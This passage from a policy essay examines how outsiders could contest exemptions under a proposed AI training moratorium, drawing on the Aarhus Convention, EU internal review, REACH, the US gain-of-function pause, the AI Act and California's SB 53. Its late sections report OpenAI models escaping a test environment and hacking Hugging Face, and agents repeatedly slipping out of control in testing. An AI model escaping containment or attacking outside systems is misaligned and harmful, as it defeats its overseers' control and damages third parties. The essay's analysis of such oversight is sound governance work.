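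These figures probably understate the committee's eventual influence, since they cover only a few early rulings and some governments take a very long time to act. Bechtel (2025), in *2025 Aarhus Meeting of the Parties*, credits the committee with changes to the law in Germany, the Czech Republic and the UK as well as the EU. Bechtel is a lawyer at ClientEarth, which has an interest in the procedure, but the changes are specific enough to check.

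A slow success is worth much less against a single AI exemption than against a bad law that would otherwise remain in force for decades. If the drug-discovery model turned out to be dangerous, a better exemption procedure ten years later would come too late.

### Ten complaints a year

The committee numbers complaints in the order they arrive. It had received 169 by June 2019, and the numbering had reached 233 by the middle of 2026. About nine a year have arrived since 2019, compared with about ten a year over the whole period, so the rate has not risen.

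About 35 percent of complaints have been inadmissible or have closed without findings, according to Landmark Chambers' *A cornucopia of Aarhus news*, which would be roughly 80 of the 233. By March 2025 the committee had adopted more than 90 sets of findings, with several more on the way, so about 50 complaints may still be unresolved. The study of rulings on access to justice counted 13 cases in which the committee cleared the government.

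Almost all complaints under the procedure come from the public. Governments can also complain about each other, but *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee 2004-2025* (Schneider and Andrusevych, 2026), a selective collection with nearly 100 case summaries, includes only two cases that began with a submission from a government. If states are as reluctant to accuse each other over AI as over the environment, the draft AI treaty's dispute procedure, which is open only to states, may go unused.

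Fifteen of Schneider and Andrusevych's entries concern the UK and one concerns Turkmenistan. The UK seems unlikely to break the Convention fifteen times as often as Turkmenistan, but it has many environmental lawyers who know how to complain.

The committee takes years to reach its findings, and governments often take years more to act on them.

| Subject of the complaint | Filed | Final findings | What happened next |
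|---|---|---|---|
| Access to EU judges and internal review | 2008 | 2017 | The EU changed its law in 2021 |
| Challenges to EU decisions on state aid | 2015 | 2021 | The EU changed its rules in 2025 |
| UK consultation on draft laws | 2017 | 2025 | The parties postponed their decision |

When Bechtel wrote in March 2025, most of the complaints the committee was resolving dated from 2015 to 2017. Some cases move faster, such as the 2020 complaints about the Netherlands and Spain, on which the committee issued findings in 2025.

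The parties have accepted that some problems cannot wait that long. In 2021 they agreed to create a separate official, the Special Rapporteur on Environmental Defenders, to respond quickly when people are harassed for using their rights under the Convention. An AI treaty could similarly divide the work between two bodies, one for questions about how the exemption procedure works, which can take longer to answer, and another for exemptions that need review within a month.

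A moratorium with a hundred exemptions a year could easily produce as many complaints as the ten a year that the Aarhus committee receives. In the invented example of that size, outsiders made between 5 and 21. The committee has fallen years behind on its complaints, partly because it also follows up old cases, answers requests for advice and handles referrals from the Special Rapporteur.

### The UK refuses

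The third case in the table led to the most serious dispute in the committee's history. In October 2017 Friends of the Earth complained that the UK had not properly consulted the public on the bill that would end the authority of EU law in Britain. The committee found against the UK in 2025, long after the bill had become law and the UK had left the EU.

The parties met a few weeks after the committee adopted the findings, and the UK would not endorse them. According to Day's *UK defies Aarhus Convention compliance*, the UK also rejected older findings about the high cost of going to court, and first proposed that the parties postpone all the committee's findings on every country for four years. The EU proposed deferring only the recent ones. A draft of its position would have required findings to reach the parties at least nine or twelve months before a meeting. This would have delayed or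 trimmed decisions on eight countries, six of them EU members.

Governments had some reason to complain about the timetable, because a few weeks is not long to study a legal ruling that may bind 48 parties. But the previous six meetings had worked to the same timetable, and the committee had met every deadline. Its chair, Áine Ryall, told the parties that "we have played by your rules". Another member, the former EU advocate general Eleanor Sharpston, said that the parties could change the rules for the future but not retrospectively. The EU then gave way. The parties postponed only the decision on the UK. The UK also reserved its position on any new interpretation in the decisions about other countries.

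In April 2026 the committee asked the UK for a plan of action anyway. The UK refused, saying that the parties had never endorsed the decision and that producing a plan would not support the "long-term integrity" of the procedure. Schneider and Andrusevych note that by July the findings on the UK bill were the only ones the parties had not endorsed. One such case in more than twenty years is a good record, but other governments will have noticed that the UK has faced few consequences so far for refusing.

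The parties could have put the UK decision to a vote. They did that in 2021 when Belarus resisted a decision about its treatment of environmental activists, and Belarus left the Convention the following year. A compliance procedure that depends on consensus is weak against a determined government, but outvoting that government may lead it to leave. The Convention can survive without Belarus, but an AI moratorium probably could not survive the loss of the United States or China, so a ruling that either of them strongly opposed would be very hard to enforce.

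### Too much work and too little money

At the November 2025 meeting the parties also invited the committee to find ways of dealing with its workload. The committee discussed this in February and June 2026. One suggestion was to decide admissibility by a summary procedure, which would let it reject weak complaints sooner. The committee already had a faster procedure for admissible complaints that raise legal questions it has answered before. Faster rejections would help most if weak complaints took up much of the committee's time, but the cases that have taken longest were strong ones.

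The chair also proposed that the committee do less to follow up decisions against governments. The EU responded cautiously in the Council of the European Union's *Thirtieth meeting of the Working Group of the Parties (WGP 30)* (2026) and asked that closing existing cases remain a priority. Less follow-up would free time for new complaints, but follow-up reports and meetings are among the few ways the committee can keep pressure on a government. The EU and the UK, which have both recently had findings against them, also want the parties to be free to revise decision I/7 itself once a survey of experience with the procedure is complete.

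The committee's members are unpaid, and in March 2025 two full-time staff supported them. An open letter from NGOs, EEB's *Call for action to address critical funding needed* (2026), reported in June that one junior post would end that month, leaving the committee with part of one person's time. Contributions to the Convention are voluntary. More than half of the parties had paid nothing for 2026, and Germany and the UK were each about $300,000 or more short of the amounts suggested in a draft decision. The parties had rejected that draft, and with it any move towards a fixed scale of contributions.

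Martins argues in *Aarhus Convention* that governments unhappy with the committee's findings are deliberately underfunding it. The evidence is mixed. The EU has clashed with the committee as often as any other party, yet the NGOs' letter lists it among the parties that paid more than their suggested share for 2025. Several of the worst payers, such as Turkmenistan and Guinea-Bissau, have hardly featured in the committee's cases. The UN is also short of money. But underfunding has the same effect on the committee whether governments are hostile or careless, and the parties that opposed a fixed scale knew the money was running out.

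A panel for AI exemptions should not depend on voluntary payments from the governments whose decisions it reviews. Applicants could instead pay a fee with each application into a fund that neither they nor the exemption body controls. Firms that can fund a training run above 10^24 FLOP can afford this fee, which would cover a share of a lawyer's salary.

### What carries over to AI exemptions

The committee judges whether governments have met their duties under the Convention, which are mostly procedural. It does not re-decide individual permits. In 2025 it found that the Netherlands had broken the Convention when Utrecht Province raised its wind-power target from 50–60 megawatts to 65.5 without consulting the public early enough. The resulting draft decision recommended that Dutch provinces consult the public before setting such targets. It did not address whether 65.5 megawatts was a sensible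 figure or require Utrecht to withdraw the target.

In the drug-discovery case, a similar committee could ask whether the exemption body had published its reasons, given outsiders time to comment, and considered their comments, but it could not decide whether the model was more general than the firm claimed. Under the current draft treaty, it could not even ask about procedure, because the article on exemptions does not require any of these steps.

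The treaty would also have to settle who answers complaints. Aarhus complaints are always against a party to the Convention, but the technical body that grants AI exemptions would be an international organisation, not a party to the treaty. The ClientEarth case is encouraging because the EU had to answer to outsiders for the conduct of its own institutions, though only because it had chosen to join the Convention. An AI treaty could directly require the technical body to answer complaints.

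Secrecy would be harder to deal with. The Aarhus committee can do most of its work from laws, court judgments and official correspondence, nearly all of which it can publish. It must protect trade secrets and defence information given to it in confidence, but any party to the Convention may ask to see such material if it relates to a recommendation, provided that party also keeps it confidential. Applied to AI, that rule would let every member government request details of how a laboratory trains its models. Laboratories would resist handing anything over, and the rule would spread knowledge that a moratorium is supposed to contain. A panel reviewing exemptions would have to be able to read the file without passing it on to governments.

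The Aarhus Convention's record shows that many governments will let the public complain about them to an international body, and will mostly tolerate the results, when the subject is environmental procedure. The United States and China, the two governments that matter most for an AI moratorium, have not joined the convention and have never accepted even this limited kind of complaint.

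## Letting NGOs ask for a second look, as the EU does

Under the EU's Aarhus Regulation, an environmental NGO can ask an institution to review its own decision, and can go to court if the institution refuses to change it. Unlike the Aarhus committee's process, this internal review can cover individual permits.

Internal review is probably the closest existing model for complaints about AI exemptions. An NGO does not have to show that a decision harmed it. It can ask for review of a permission that the European Commission, the EU's executive, gave to a single firm, and the Commission must reply with written reasons by a deadline. The technical body in the draft AI treaty could run a similar procedure without waiting for a new committee.

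### Who can ask, and by when

The EU's *Regulation (EC) No 1367/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* entitles an NGO to request a review if it meets four criteria. The NGO must be an independent, non-profit legal person under a member state's law. Its primary stated objective must be to promote environmental protection. It must have existed for more than two years and be actively pursuing that objective. The subject of its request must fall within its objective and activities.

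The EU widened the procedure in 2021, after the Aarhus committee criticised it. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Regulation (EC)* (2021), added two routes for other members of the public. People can request a review if the decision impairs their rights and affects them more directly than the public at large. Otherwise, they must show a sufficient public interest and collect 4,000 supporters from at least five member states, with at least 250 from each. Either way, an eligible NGO or a lawyer must represent them.

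These routes opened in April 2023, but *Balancing EU Autonomy and International Obligations* reports that two and a half years later the Commission had received no requests under them. Two communities of Sami reindeer herders came close to making one when they joined an NGO in contesting the Commission's support for raw-materials projects in Sweden. *The 'Aarhus Action for Annulment' or 'Climate Change Litigation Beyond Plaumann?'* (Dukarm, 2026) considers them a textbook example of people whom a decision affects directly. The Commission checked only whether the lead NGO qualified and did not consider the communities' own standing.

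The first public route would be almost useless against an AI exemption because hardly anyone could show the personal harm it requires. People could collect signatures, but these would show only that the signers were worried, and the exemption body would need to know whether the worry was justified.

An NGO must make its request within eight weeks of the decision's adoption, notification or publication, whichever comes last. The institution then has 16 weeks from the end of that period to reply, or 22 if it needs longer. The decision stays in force until the reply, which can come 30 weeks later, so some training runs would finish before even this faster procedure did. Institutions must also publish all requests and final replies.

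### Many requests and few successes

Before the 2021 amendment, the Commission rejected requests mainly because they concerned general decisions, such as extending a pesticide's approval for all manufacturers. The amendment opened these decisions to review, and the number of requests rose sharply.

| | Before the amendment | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to the Commission | 48 in about 14 years | 79 by February 2026 |
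| Average per year | 3 to 4 | About 18 |
| Admissibility | About 80% inadmissible, at least in part | Roughly as many rejected on substance as on admissibility |
| Results | No decision revised or withdrawn | All 22 climate requests rejected, 8 of them after an examination of substance |

The figures come from *Balancing EU Autonomy* and Dukarm. Before the amendment, the Commission found only nine requests admissible and disagreed with all nine, usually with a brief explanation. Pesticides account for 34 of the 127 requests so far, more than any other subject.

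The Commission may have been right every time, but NGOs have won some cases in court. In 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld ClientEarth's win against the European Investment Bank, which had refused to review its decision to finance a biomass power plant in Spain. In November 2025 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, ruled for NGOs that had objected to the Commission's repeated extensions of expiring pesticide approvals. An exemption body might be tempted to keep extending AI exemptions in the same way, because an extension is easier than a fresh assessment.

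De Lucia, a professor of administrative law, argues that the 2021 amendment widened who can complain and which decisions they can challenge, but did not make the review fair. An institution that has just defended a decision against internal and external critics is unlikely to welcome another challenge to it.

### A chemicals law that works like a moratorium

REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, resembles a moratorium with exemptions. The EU lists especially dangerous substances, and after a set date nobody may use one unless the Commission has authorised that use. If the applicant cannot show that it adequately controls the risk, it must show that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. Two expert committees at the European Chemicals Agency advise the Commission on each application.

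REACH therefore has the written test that the draft AI treaty lacks. A complainant can point to something specific the applicant had to show and argue that the applicant didn't show it.

One of the listed substances is DEHP, a plasticiser that softens PVC and can harm human reproduction. Three recycling firms applied for authorisation to keep processing old PVC that contained it. The agency's committees noted weaknesses in the firms' information, and the European Parliament urged the Commission to refuse. The Commission still granted the authorisation in June 2016.

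In August ClientEarth requested an internal review. It argued that the application was incomplete and that the Commission had misjudged the risks, the benefits and the alternatives. It also relied on the precautionary principle, under which authorities may act against a serious danger before the science is certain. The Commission rejected the request in December.

ClientEarth then went to the General Court. It could challenge the Commission's refusal because that was addressed to it, but it had little hope of challenging the authorisation directly, because the EU's judges almost never let NGOs do that. The question was therefore how far a challenge to the refusal could also contest the authorisation of the chemical.

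The court's 2019 answer was fairly generous to NGOs. As Dukarm explains, judges can consider objections to the original decision if the NGO raised them in its request, because the judges have to examine how the Commission dealt with those objections. Without this rule, the Commission could have protected a bad authorisation with a careful reply to the request. But the court rejected ClientEarth's objections and dismissed the case. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in 2021, five years after the authorisation.

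### How much an NGO has to prove

The Court of Justice set out the standard of evidence in another case in 2019, in which the NGO TestBioTech contested the authorisation of a genetically modified soybean. A request must contain facts or legal arguments substantial enough to raise "serious doubts" about the institution's assessment. The NGO does not have to prove the assessment wrong. An adviser to the court described its task as a burden of raising the issue. The General Court had earlier held that once an NGO raises serious doubts, the Commission must examine all the relevant information on its own initiative.

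Winning in court is much harder. An NGO cannot add arguments or facts that were missing from its request. On complex technical questions the judges look only for a "manifest error", so the NGO's evidence has to make the Commission's assessment implausible. If the NGO succeeds, the judges annul the Commission's reply, and the Commission must deal with the request again. The ruling does not annul the original decision, although Dukarm expects that it would usually affect that decision too.

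In the drug-discovery case, the NGO might be able to raise serious doubts from public information. For example, it might show that similar models needed a tenth of the computation, or that the firm has been hiring people to write programming exercises. Neither fact would prove that the model is general, but either would be a good reason to look at the training data. The NGO would have almost no chance of showing a manifest error, because the evidence would be in the file it cannot see. The duty to investigate serious doubts would therefore help it more than the right to go to court.

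A second REACH case shows how much the burden of proof matters. In 2016 the Commission authorised the use of two lead-based pigments in paint. ClientEarth and other NGOs requested an internal review (number 38 on the Commission's public list), and the Commission rejected their request. But Sweden had also challenged the authorisation in court, which member states can do without requesting an internal review first.

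Sweden won in 2019, when the General Court annulled the authorisation because the Commission had not properly established that there were no suitable alternatives. The court held that if uncertainty remained after the Commission's examination, the applicant had not proved its case, and the Commission could not make up for this by attaching conditions to the authorisation. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2021.

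So at least one authorisation that had been upheld on internal review was unlawful. The case also suggests that an applicant should not get an AI exemption if nobody can establish whether the proposed model is narrow. Under the General Court's reasoning, the technical body's power to monitor and pause an exempt run would not make up for the missing evidence.

### The state aid reform

EU law also generally bans state aid, meaning government support that favours particular firms, but allows exemptions. Governments usually need the Commission's approval before paying it. Until 2025, NGOs could not request an internal review of these approvals, even if the subsidised project broke environmental law. The Commission changed its rules in May that year, after the Aarhus committee found against the EU in a case about the Hinkley Point nuclear power station. ClientEarth welcomed the change as "long-overdue"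 in *Commission's access to justice reform bridges the gap between State aid decisions* (2025).

The criteria for NGOs and the deadlines are much the same as under the Aarhus Regulation, but other members of the public cannot make requests. The new procedure applies only where the Commission has opened a formal investigation and then approved the aid, which happens 12 to 18 times a year. The Commission clears most aid without such an investigation. According to the European Commission's *State aid* (2025), a presentation to national officials, the procedure also excludes investigations that were already open on 13 June 2025.

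The European Commission's *Practical Guidance in Connection with the Internal Review Mechanism* also requires the NGO to show that the subsidised activity, or some feature inseparable from the purpose of the aid, breaks a specific rule of environmental law. The Commission's presentation gives the example of a subsidy for running wind farms. A fault in the farms' operating licences would not be enough, because the licences were legally separate from the subsidy.

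Laka, a Dutch anti-nuclear group, made the first request in September 2025, concerning aid for a research reactor and an isotope plant at Petten. The Commission rejected the request as inadmissible because it had approved the aid without a formal investigation.

This limit means that outsiders can question only the approvals that the Commission has already examined most thoroughly. There is a case for it, since the Commission is supposed to open a formal investigation whenever it has serious difficulty deciding whether to approve the aid. But if the Commission wrongly sees no difficulty, outsiders cannot make it look again. The governments that belong to the Aarhus Convention still accepted the reform, and found the EU in compliance in November 2025.

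An AI treaty could easily create a similar gap. The draft treaty allows the technical body to presume approval for whole classes of smaller training runs. If outsiders could complain only about exemptions that had gone through a full assessment, no one could contest the decision to skip that assessment.

### Adapting the criteria to AI

If an AI treaty copied the EU's criteria for NGOs, a complainant would have to be independent, non-profit, more than two years old, registered in a member state, and primarily concerned with the risks of AI. These criteria would exclude some complainants who ought to be heard, and would do little to stop a group that an AI company had set up or paid to act on its behalf.

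| Criterion | Industry-funded front group | Newly founded group | Group from a non-member state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Fails only if someone discovers its funding | Passes | May fail if its government supervises it |
| Non-profit | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| More than two years old | Passes if the firm planned ahead or funded an existing group | Fails | Passes |
| AI risk as primary purpose | Passes on paper | Passes | Passes |
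| Registered in a member state | Passes | Passes | Fails |

A laboratory might use an NGO as a front group, paying it to attack a competitor's exemption. It might also pay a friendly NGO to file a deliberately weak complaint against the laboratory's own exemption, so that the laboratory could cite the rejection as proof that its project was sound. EU law offers some protection against the second tactic. An institution can answer several requests together, but it should consider each on its merits, and rejecting one should not prejudice the others.

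The non-profit criterion hardly helps, because trade associations are usually non-profit as well. A non-profit can also control a company, as OpenAI's foundation still did after the 2025 restructuring. Testing a group's purpose is not much better, since anyone can write a suitable purpose into a charter. Even sincere groups can interpret the same purpose in opposite ways. The European Commission's list includes ten requests about national energy and climate plans, many from groups that oppose wind farms because they want to protect landscapes. That is an environmental aim, but other environmental groups want the wind farms built.

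That leaves independence, which the Aarhus Regulation does not define. Excluding every NGO that takes money linked to the AI industry would be too strict, because it could rule out many of those that know enough to contest an exemption. Jaan Tallinn, for example, has been a major funder of AI safety organisations and also led an early investment round in Anthropic.

It would be better to require an NGO to name its main funders and anyone who paid for the complaint. If the money came from the applicant, the exemption body should reject the complaint. If a competitor paid for it, the body should treat it as the competitor's own complaint and apply whatever rules it has for rival firms. A determined company could still hide its payments by routing them through several foundations, but its front group would have to raise serious doubts with evidence that others could check. A complaint that did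 so would deserve an answer whoever had paid for it.

**New groups.** Requiring an NGO to be two years old makes it harder to invent one for a single complaint, but two years is longer than most training runs last. The rule would also exclude a group that a laboratory's former employees had founded a few months earlier, even though they might know more about the project than anyone else outside the firm. A new group should be able to file jointly with an established one, as the Sami communities did. It would need the older group to agree, but it could approach several.

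The requirement that AI risk be the group's *primary* purpose is also too narrow. Relevant work should be enough, since a patients' organisation or a chemistry society could have useful things to say about a drug-discovery model.

**Groups from outside the agreement.** People in countries that have not joined the treaty would face the same danger from a badly judged exemption, and some would have the skill to notice it. The Aarhus Convention forbids discriminating against organisations based on where they have their registered seat. The main worry is that a hostile government might use an NGO to slow down other countries' projects or to learn about them. But a complaint would not entitle the NGO to see the file, and a complaint without evidence would soon be rejected. The NGO could also appoint a representative in a member state, whom the exemption body could question and, if the NGO had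 lied, hold responsible.

Independence from governments is a harder problem. China closely supervises its NGOs, so a strict test would exclude nearly all of them, and Beijing would have good reason to call the procedure one-sided. A more practical rule would require NGOs to be independent of the applicant and the exemption body, and to disclose any government funding or supervision. A state-supervised Chinese group could then contest an American company's exemption, but not one that the Chinese government had requested for itself.

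With these changes, the rule might read:

> A non-profit organisation from any country may request a review of an exemption if it:
>
> 1. is independent of the applicant and of the exemption body;
> 2. has worked publicly for at least two years on AI or on the field in which the exempt model will be used, or files jointly with an organisation that has;
> 3. names everyone who paid for the request or provided more than 5 percent of its income in the past two years, and discloses any government funding or supervision; and
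> 4. has a representative in a member state.
>
> If a competitor of the applicant paid for the request, or provided more than 20 percent of the organisation's income in that period, the exemption body shall treat the request as the competitor's own.

The percentages are only a starting point. If they are too high, a laboratory can stay just below them and still strongly influence a small NGO. If they are too low, NGOs will spend much of a short filing period preparing their accounts. The exemption body could reduce that burden by letting organisations register in advance and update their details once a year, so that an NGO with a complaint about the drug-discovery model could start work on the complaint immediately.

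## Complaint routes for researchers, and what AI law already offers

An NGO that wanted to contest the drug-discovery exemption would need someone who could identify flaws in the application. AI researchers are the obvious people to ask, and some might prefer to complain themselves. They know more than most NGOs about how models learn, and unlike a rival firm, they usually gain nothing when a project stops.

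### What researchers know and what they risk

A university group could compare the application with published work on chemistry models and judge whether the firm needs so much data and computation. It could also run experiments, because the draft treaty lets anyone train a model with up to 10^22 FLOP without approval. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took roughly 10^21 FLOP or less to develop. If the exemption body had published the firm's mix of training data, the group could train a small model on a similar mix and see whether it learned to program. The result would only be suggestive, because the exempt run is 3,000 times larger and many findings from small experiments do not hold at scale.

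The treaty's limits on research could hinder this work, because a test of general abilities might count as restricted research, and the group would then have to ask the technical body first. Scher's catalogue of ways to verify a halt also includes reviewing some research before publication and interviewing the researchers most able to break the rules, who may number only in the tens of thousands worldwide. The technical body could end up vetting criticism of its own decision, written by people it monitors. Researchers should be free to send evidence to the review panel without anyone's approval.

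Many researchers also depend on the laboratories for jobs, funding, computing time or early access to models. Everyone benefits from a sound complaint, but the person who signs it takes the risk, so each researcher has a reason to leave it to somebody else. Withholding the signer's name offers less protection than it would in a larger field, because a detailed technical argument may reveal who wrote it.

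### A pause on dangerous virus research

The United States has already run a research moratorium with exemptions, in virology. Gain-of-function research gives a virus new abilities, sometimes the ability to spread more easily or cause worse disease. In two 2011 studies described in Discover, researchers produced a bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. In July 2014, a group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group asked for a halt to such experiments until the risks had been properly assessed.

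That October the government stopped releasing new money for this work. The policy from HHS, the US health department, covered projects that might reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Researchers who already had federal funding were only encouraged to stop, and the policy did not apply to privately funded work.

The head of a funding agency could grant an exception to the pause after deciding that the research was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security", according to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*. NIH, the National Institutes of Health, is the main US funder of medical research. Francis Collins, its director at the time, later said that the pause had affected 21 projects and that 10 of them, on flu or MERS, had received exceptions over the following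 years. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* takes these figures from the New York Times.

So nearly half of the affected projects went ahead, on a ground that concerns need but does not mention safety. A scientist who thought an experiment might cause an outbreak could not show that the exception broke the rule, because a dangerous experiment can still be urgent. The draft AI treaty has the opposite gap, since the Director-General must deem a project safe but does not have to find that anyone needs it. A good test for AI exemptions would cover both need and safety.

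The official who decided on exceptions also ran the agency that funded the research. Many of the virologists best placed to criticise an exception depended on NIH for grants, much as AI researchers depend on laboratories.

Outside scientists had a large part in the policy debate. HHS promised in an explanatory note that life scientists and the government would weigh the risks and benefits of this research in general. Officials assessed individual projects case by case, drawing on the results of earlier studies, according to the minutes of a federal biosecurity board, NSABB (2014). NIH also wrote to the researchers it had identified as covered to tell them that the pause was narrower than they might have thought. The policy gave critics of an exempted project no procedure of their own.

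### After the pause

NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, and a new framework required a health department committee to review the riskiest proposals before NIH funded them. The committee provided a second opinion but worked in private. In 2019 Science magazine revealed that the department had approved two bird flu projects without announcing it. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Tom Inglesby objected in the Washington Post that outsiders could not judge a decision made in private. Although both were well-known experts who did not need a laboratory's favour, a newspaper article was still the best way they had to complain.

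In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which again paused "dangerous" gain-of-function research and called for a new policy. NIH asked staff at NIAID, its infectious disease institute, to list the projects that might qualify. The staff also judged which of these were actually dangerous and removed the rest. According to an NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the agency's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, called for the full list and had every project on it temporarily paused.

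Between 2014 and 2025, the worry shifted from officials exempting too much to their exempting too little. The staff may well have been right about some of the projects they removed. A review panel could have compared the staff's reasons with Memoli's, but outside scientists had no way to request one.

### What anyone can tell the EU

The EU's AI Act gives outsiders more formal rights. Article 85 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*) lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a market surveillance authority, a public body that checks whether products on sale obey the law. *EU AI Act Decoded*, a note by the law firm Steptoe, points out that complainants do not need a special interest in the matter.

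The authority must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work and handle it under its own procedures. Article 85 does not oblige it to investigate or to tell the complainant what it decided. EU data protection law is much stronger, because it lets a person go to court after hearing nothing about a complaint for three months. The EU amended the AI Act in the summer of 2026, but the updated text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* keeps the same wording for Article 85.

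Some of these complaints go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other firms build products on. According to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, the office's complaint form mainly covers AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which set out model developers' duties, including assessing and reducing systemic risks. The public can therefore use the form to complain about a chatbot, but not about the model inside it. This leaves out the university group's doubts about the drug-discovery project, which all concern the model.

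### Firms that build on a model

Article 89 lets "downstream providers", firms whose AI systems incorporate a general-purpose model, complain that the model's developer has broken the Act. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* asks them to explain why they qualify and to give enough information for an assessment. They can write in any official EU language and email the signed form, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

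*Article 89* lists what a complaint must contain, but not what the AI Office should do after receiving one. A firm may prefer to settle the matter privately, because complaining means accusing a supplier whose model it needs.

A university group might qualify to complain if it released a free tool built on the model, since the Act treats free products much like paid ones. But nobody outside the laboratory can build on a model before its release, so outsiders would gain the right to complain only after the training run had ended, too late for a review to stop it.

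### Alerts from the scientific panel

Article 90 gives researchers their strongest role. The Commission selects a scientific panel of experts who must be independent of AI developers. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" with its reasons. After informing a board of member state representatives, the office may then use its investigative powers, which include testing the model.

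The AI Office can decide not to act on an alert. It would probably find one hard to ignore, though, because the Commission chose the panel's experts for their competence. An alert also protects individual researchers, since it carries the panel's name. A scientist with doubts about the drug-discovery model could raise them with a panel member without going public.

The Commission's control over membership is a weakness. If the technical body under an AI treaty chose its own scientific critics, it might choose lenient ones. National academies of science could nominate them instead, with a cap on each country's share of the seats.

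### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) lists its new powers to demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). On 24 August the office sent developers its first formal requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) describes these requests as less simple than their title suggested.

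The Commission does not appear to have published how many complaints it has received, and no alert from the scientific panel has become public. The panel did not meet in person until 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Gao reports that only eight member states had named their market surveillance contact point by March, seven months after the deadline, and that the summer's amendments postponed most rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later.

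The office's first hard case arose from incidents at AI labs. In July, two of OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post. By October, Euronews was reporting on the consequences in Brussels in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

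Complainants would probably see little of the evidence in such a case. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that under draft procedural rules from October, even the company under investigation would have access to the file only through outside advisers.

### The Midas Project and OpenAI

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and it forbids misleading statements about whether they have done so. The Midas Project, a small nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety promises, brought the first public test of the law within weeks.

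In February OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* treated it as "High" risk for cybersecurity, the first model to get that label, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it reached the threshold. The Midas Project said that under OpenAI's own framework this label required safeguards against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work, and that OpenAI had not shown it had them.

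OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the company had meant to require the safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex could not do this, but admitted having no definitive way to measure it. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the California Attorney General's office, when asked about the allegation, would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

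The Midas Project compared OpenAI's framework with the safety report, using no inside information, and noticed that they did not seem to match. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's own account, Gallagher writes that two independent experts, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, also concluded that the wording was clear. Gallagher adds that no independent body could settle the dispute before the model's release. A ruling would also have helped OpenAI, which may have been right.

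After the Hugging Face attack in July, the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, pointed out that the models responsible had worked on their own for days. OpenAI could no longer use the same excuse for its newer models, although the attack does not prove that the earlier model could have worked alone for that long.

By then OpenAI had also published a second document, a Frontier Governance Framework, to meet the requirements of SB 53. It committed the company to giving each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) found no such tiers in the safety reports for the three major releases since May. OpenAI said again that it was confident it had complied.

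This second allegation was stronger than the first, because anybody could check whether the tiers were there. Outsiders have no access to the file, so complaints will be easier to make and to judge if an exemption's conditions are as concrete as "publish a risk tier for each category". The exemption body should also fix the conditions when it grants the exemption, so that the applicant cannot replace them later.

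### What California did

The state eventually acted, though not visibly on the Midas Project's complaints. The Attorney General opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

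On 16 November the state sued OpenAI. The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the laws on unfair competition and nuisance but not SB 53. Like the Midas Project, the complaint accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies. It also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that it is working on the problem and that every major laboratory faces it, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

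The state also says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is true, even an authority with legal powers can struggle to get evidence from a laboratory after something has gone wrong. An exemption body is in a better position because it can require full access for a review panel as a condition of the exemption.

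Four NGOs had already gone to court without waiting for the state. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The groups want the court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Private plaintiffs generally have to show that they have lost money or property to use this law, which will be difficult for groups whose main concern is a catastrophe that has not happened. SB 53 does not help them, because only the Attorney General can sue for its penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

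### Where these routes stand

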